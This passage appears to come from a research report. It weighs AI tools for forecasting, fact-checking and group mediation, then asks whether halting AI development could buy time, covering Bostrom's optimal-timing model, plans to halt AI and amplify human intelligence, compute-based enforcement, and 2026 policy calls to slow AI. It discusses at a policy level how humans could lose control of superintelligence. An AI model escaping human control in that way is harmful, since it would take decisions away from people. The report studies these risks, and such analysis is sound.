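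Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose relations between two countries are equally likely to be calm or tense, with a 1% risk of war if they are calm and 10% if they are tense. The countries sign an arms treaty 80% of the time when relations are calm and 20% when they are tense, and the treaty has no effect on the risk of war. The correct forecast is then a 2.8% risk of war if they sign and 8.2% if they don't. A minister who read this forecast would think the treaty prevents most wars, when in fact countries with calm relations are more likely to sign. To advise her properly, the AI has to estimate the treaty's effect, which a forecasting tournament about elections and data centres doesn't test.

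AI forecasts already have a clear advantage in price and speed. Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an official could put twenty questions to an AI in a morning.

### Fact-checking by crowds and AI

Community Notes on X is the best example of a tool that improves collective judgement outside a laboratory. Volunteers propose notes that correct or explain a post, and other volunteers rate them. The software then estimates the numbers in this equation from all the ratings:

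rating ≈ μ + r + h + (v × w)

Here μ is the average rating, r is how generous the rater usually is, and h is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers v and w are the positions of the rater and the note on a spectrum of opinion, which in practice runs roughly from political left to right. If only left-wing raters like a note, v × w accounts for their ratings and h stays low. X shows a note to everyone only if h is high enough, which usually requires support from people who normally disagree.

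*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, and another that found reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% once it had a note. The main weakness of Community Notes is that volunteers take time to write notes and are too few to cover everything.

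Since September 2025, AI has been able to propose notes too, though people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for its owner, report that their own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. The daily number of notes shown rose by 86% over about a year. AI and people seem to cover different posts. Of the posts with a note on display, 42% had notes only from AI, and 30% had none proposed by AI.

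*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) tested a separate AI writer for three months, comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters of all political leanings preferred the AI's notes on average, though by less among those on the right and those with strong views. X nevertheless showed a smaller share of the AI's notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%), at least partly because the AI could start work only after users had flagged a post, so its notes came later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

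Raters who agree across party lines can still share a mistake, so a helpful rating doesn't prove that a note is true. But the design is a sensible response to persuasive AI, because the AI can't publish a note unless people with opposing views rate it helpful. Its main limit is human attention, since a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

### Helping groups to agree

Correcting a post is much easier than settling an argument. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* on an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

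1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a large number of statements that the group might be able to agree on.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the winners. Because it uses rankings, members can't gain influence just by exaggerating how strongly they feel.
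5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the AI revises it in the same way.

The experiment involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The main result, reported in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), was that just over 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators. That is a small margin over the 50% expected if participants had no preference. The difference in speed is more impressive, as the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share of the group.

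But people can agree on a statement without agreeing on what to do. Nearly everyone could endorse "governments should take the risks of AI seriously", and a regulator still wouldn't know whether to stop the release of a particular model. The participants also had nothing at stake. Two AI companies negotiating a limit on training runs would have reasons to misstate their positions, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem would apply to them but not to strangers discussing the voting age.

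Later work has found further limits. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but people still have to write their own and read the replies. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. An assembly that used AI might therefore lose the people whose agreement it most needed.

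Talking to an AI about politics also isn't enough by itself to reduce hostility between political camps. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) predicted that conversation with an AI partner would generally do so, but found that it did no better overall than a task without AI. The AI did move people's opinions towards the other side when they defended their own view, but not when they had to argue against it.

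### From better judgement to better decisions

Tools that need mass use have succeeded mainly where someone could show them to everyone. X did this with Community Notes, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems. A debunking chatbot, by contrast, reaches only people who choose to talk to it. If a conversation lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by 12 points but only 5% of believers have one, average belief among believers falls by 0.6 points. The people who volunteer may also be those who already had doubts.

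Tools for a few officials or negotiators avoid this problem, and Douglas relies on them for the hardest tasks, such as international agreements. But there is much less evidence that they work. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government, but does not report what officials did with the forecasts. In the same article, a founder of Preseen says that hedge funds are the quickest buyers, which can act at once on anything they think will make money. Ministries do not have this financial incentive to act quickly.

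Governments have more often measured whether AI saves time than whether it improves decisions. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved made staff more productive, and neither study measured whether ministers made better decisions.

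Taiwan is a more hopeful case. In March 2024 its digital ministry convened about 450 citizens online to discuss scam advertisements, with software moderating the small groups. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law containing measures much like those the citizens had supported. But scams were already a major public concern and the ministry wanted to act, so the law might well have passed anyway.

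These results support part of the argument in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory*. Existing AI can correct false beliefs, forecast roughly as well as very skilled people, and write fact-checks that political opponents accept. Douglas was right that people could get much more from the models they have. But his threshold is about what a whole society does, and none of the experiments measured that.

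The history of forecasting is also a reason for caution. American intelligence agencies hardly used the crowd forecasts they already had, and few of the insiders whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed blamed the software. AI makes forecasts cheaper and easier to get without giving officials a reason to use them.

The hypothetical funder could pay for the missing evidence. She might find an aid agency that approves hundreds of similar projects a year, give its officials AI forecasts for a random half of the applications, and see whether the projects they choose with the forecasts succeed more often. If the forecasts raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, she would need to follow nearly 800 approved projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The decisions that matter most to Douglas, such as whether to halt the development of a dangerous AI, are too rare for a trial like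 this. Before such a decision, she could at most watch real officials use the tools in a simulated crisis.

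## Whether more time can be bought

Governments and AI companies can halt or slow the development of advanced AI, which would change the date the hypothetical funder has been trying to forecast. Even a small chance of a long halt can matter to a slow project. On Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, a 25-year programme to raise human intelligence keeps about 10% of its value. If there were a 10% chance that countries were about to agree to a 30-year halt, the programme would keep 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100%, or 19%.

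### Halting AI first, then making people more intelligent

Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to choose a long timeline. Their plan has three steps:

1. Governments shut down the development of frontier AI everywhere.
2. People invest in several ways forward that don't depend on advanced AI. Human intelligence amplification is the one Yudkowsky and Soares find most promising.
3. The more intelligent researchers work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, and only then does anyone build it.

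The first step, stopping AI, requires every country that could train a dangerous system to agree. Bostrom (2026) reports in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration that covers advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they say that people who disagree about the second step, amplifying human intelligence, can still agree to stop AI now and argue later about whether to ban or subsidise amplification.

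The second step depends completely on the first. Yudkowsky and Soares say amplification is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, because amplified researchers couldn't win a race against the AI industry. The first genetically engineered children wouldn't start their careers until around 2060, so a halt that began in 2027 would have to last into the 2060s, and perhaps the 2080s if alignment took them decades.

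The third step requires people to trust whoever decides that the solution works, although Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a group might try to seize power.

### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom argues for a much shorter delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. It may be wise to wait for a better surgeon, but the patient could die while waiting.

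He begins with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Suppose people now alive can expect another 40 years without it and 1,400 years if the launch succeeds, because medicine would then keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching raises average life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years, and would be 33% if people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch.

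The more useful model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The wait that gives people now alive the longest expected life is

wait = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly risk of death is m₀ before superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ after it (1/1,400, or about 0.07%). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is optimal in the model.

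If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, but 21% of the people alive at the start have died. A person's chance of living to see a successful launch has still risen, from 50% to 0.79 × 0.81, or 64%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about two in every hundred people would die that year who would otherwise have survived the launch, so waiting longer gains nothing.

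The table shows the best wait in other cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A higher initial risk never shortens the optimal wait, but faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten it. At an initial risk of 50%, the wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, because progress of 1% a year is too slow to be worth waiting for and progress of 90% a year makes the system fairly safe within two years.

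In Bostrom's refinements, the wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 if people care 3% less about each later year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life before it, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and if people value each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, it rises to 8.4. None of these delays is long enough for children to grow up and solve alignment.

He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can test the real thing and use it to help with the research. In eight scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause at that stage lasts between about four months and four years. In the model, reaching AGI sooner is also better in most of the scenarios where it is still years away. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Yudkowsky and Soares's plan is nearly the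 opposite, because it would stop development long before such a system exists.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, measured by the length and quality of their lives. He leaves future generations for later work and says that his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

Leaving out future generations greatly shortens the best wait. For someone who wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives, individual deaths drop out of the calculation, and the only drawback of waiting is the risk that something else destroys humanity first. If that risk is h per year, the best wait becomes (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (h + r) / h]. With h at 0.1%, a figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner also used, the wait in the worked case rises from 9.4 years to about 38. With h at 1%, it is about 17 years. By comparison, raising the initial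 risk from 50% to 95% in Bostrom's own model adds only six years.

The 38-year figure depends on safety improving by a tenth every year for four decades, and Bostrom is probably right that progress would slow down. But the calculation shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree by decades about how long to wait. The 25-year programme would fit within a delay of 38 years but not one of nine.

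Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people wouldn't accept a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should need the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. This is a strong objection to basing policy on the model, because even a surgeon who has calculated that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent.

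Readers who discussed *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong made the related point that living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that although caring about children favours waiting, caring about elderly parents favours hurrying. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That may be true, but a government can put its citizens first and still care whether humanity goes extinct. His better defence is that concern for existing people may be one part of a correct moral view, so it is worth knowing what that part implies we should do.

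Another reader argued that permanent servitude would be worse than death, and that everyone else might face it if a few powerful people aligned AI to themselves. This possibility would favour waiting if the time were used to make sure nobody could gain such power, but hurrying if delay helped someone gain it.

Several readers thought there were safer ways to extend lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it best to wait longer for advanced AI, because fewer people would die during the wait. Anti-ageing research is therefore an unusual kind of broad investment, since it helps people directly and also reduces the harm done by waiting.

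### Practical objections to a halt

**Enforcement.** A country could sign a treaty and secretly break it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) replies that large AI systems need specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. He proposes that governments track the computing power developers use and set hard limits on how much anyone can use to train or run a model. Security features in the chips would help enforce the limits. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack either full autonomy or broad competence.

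This is a good answer for the next few years, but it gets weaker as better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Bostrom warns that a pause might last until people could run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and by then nobody could enforce it. The limits would have to keep falling, or governments would have to restrict research on algorithms too, which is much harder to monitor than a data centre.

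A longer halt is also more likely to fail. If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting five years, 67% of lasting twenty and 36% of lasting fifty. The plan to halt AI and then amplify human intelligence therefore needs a far more durable treaty than a short pause would.

**A race after the halt.** If a halt stops large training runs but not chip production, companies can catch up suddenly when it ends. If the largest affordable training run would otherwise double in size every year, a company could jump to a run 32 times as large after a five-year halt, without the experience it would have gained from the models in between. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, see a similar danger in banning only the use of advanced AI, since investors could keep funding research and release very capable systems all at once when the ban ended. Limiting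 chips as well would reduce the jump, and governments could lift the limits in stages, with safety tests at each one. But they would have to agree on the stages before the halt ended, while the companies with the most to gain pressed them to hurry.

Halting AI could concentrate power. Bostrom fears that an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere could become totalitarian. A ban that exempts national security might be worse, because it would move AI into military programmes with less public oversight. Aguirre answers that the race is already concentrating power in a few giant companies, and that superintelligence would take it away from people altogether. Both dangers are real, so much depends on how the halt is designed. Inspectors who can only count chips and check that data centres are idle are less threatening than an agency that reads researchers' correspondence. This is another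 reason to prefer limits on hardware to limits on ideas, even though hardware limits will eventually stop working.

**Wasted time.** Extra years make AI safer only if people use them well. Sterri and Skjelbred worry that a ban lasting decades could stall alignment research, because the public might come to see it as a step towards the systems it had rejected. Even if supporters of the ban distinguished alignment research from work on building those systems and let it continue, researchers would lack the more advanced systems from which Bostrom expects them to learn most. Human intelligence amplification and institutional reform don't need those systems, so an early halt would hinder them less than it would hinder alignment research.

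A pause that comes too early can also make a later one harder. Bostrom points out that if a pause seems to have been pointless, people will be less willing to repeat it when it would help. But even a failed campaign for a pause might get safety research more money or lead governments to prepare.

### The calls for slower development in 2026

In the least ambitious kind of pause Bostrom describes, the leading AI company uses its lead to work on safety. No government has to do anything, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says leads currently last only a few months.

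The most prominent proposal of 2026 is for a somewhat longer delay. In July, AI company employees called for slower development in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sought "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Neither promise by itself slows AI development. Still, the essay was a considerable change of emphasis for Amodei, whom Haggstrom had criticised for insisting in an earlier essay that AI companies had to press ahead.

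VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in late November the US legislator Yassamin Ansari went much further, calling on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, which warned that people might lose control of such systems.

President Trump opposes this. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States rejected "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful". His government is therefore willing to discuss particular dangers with China, but not to support a halt.

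Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's September meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, but doesn't list slowing AI development.

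After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this. The rule would be useful if both armies followed it, but it wouldn't affect when anyone builds superintelligence.

Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes several Chinese experts who think American talk of slowing AI is meant to hold China back. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in quarrels between the two countries, so this is weak evidence of what the Chinese government thinks. But the suspicion is understandable while the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and any American proposal would have to bind both countries equally. Bostrom suggests a limited version in which both countries would suspend large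 training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

Public support for something stronger could still grow. Sterri and Skjelbred expect it to come from workers, because mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a technical fault than an accident is. They suggest that people who want a ban might let automation speed up, or help it along, to provoke a backlash. They admit this is ethically dubious. Faster automation would also use up some of the time the ban was supposed to provide, and if the plan became public, workers would have good reason to distrust the people behind it.

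### What one, five or twenty more years could do

The table shows how much of their value the funder's two slow projects would keep if every possible arrival date for advanced AI moved later by the same number of years. It uses Ord's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, and most of the figures are interpolations.

| Extra years | Ten-year reform, Ord | Ten-year reform, Kokotajlo | 25-year programme, Ord | 25-year programme, Kokotajlo |
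|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 37% | 11% |
| 5 | 80% | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 45% |

One extra year hardly changes the value of either project, but it could matter a great deal to people who are already working. If advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 2030, another year would give today's alignment researchers about a third more time. It would also be long enough to set up an institute that tests models (the British one took seven months) or to get forecasting tools into a few ministries that had asked for them. Amodei's proposal therefore mostly helps projects with short lead times.

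Five more years would nearly double the value of the ten-year reform under Kokotajlo's forecast. The European Union's AI Act took about that long to become enforceable for general-purpose models. In the same time, a new group of alignment researchers could finish their doctorates, but children from embryos their parents chose at the start would only just be going to school.

After twenty years those children would be adults, but few would have finished their training, and genetically engineered children would be younger still. Amplification could plausibly solve alignment only if the halt lasted several decades, and no major government supports a halt that long.

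The chance of such a halt is also a weaker reason to begin the 25-year programme now than it seems, because if countries agreed to stop for 30 years, the funder could begin then and still finish in time. A delay of one to five years would help a slow project only if the project were already under way. Inspection methods would have to be ready before any halt began. If Washington and Beijing suspended their largest training runs next year, they would need to be able to check each other's data centres from the first day. The funder could pay engineers to start developing these methods now.
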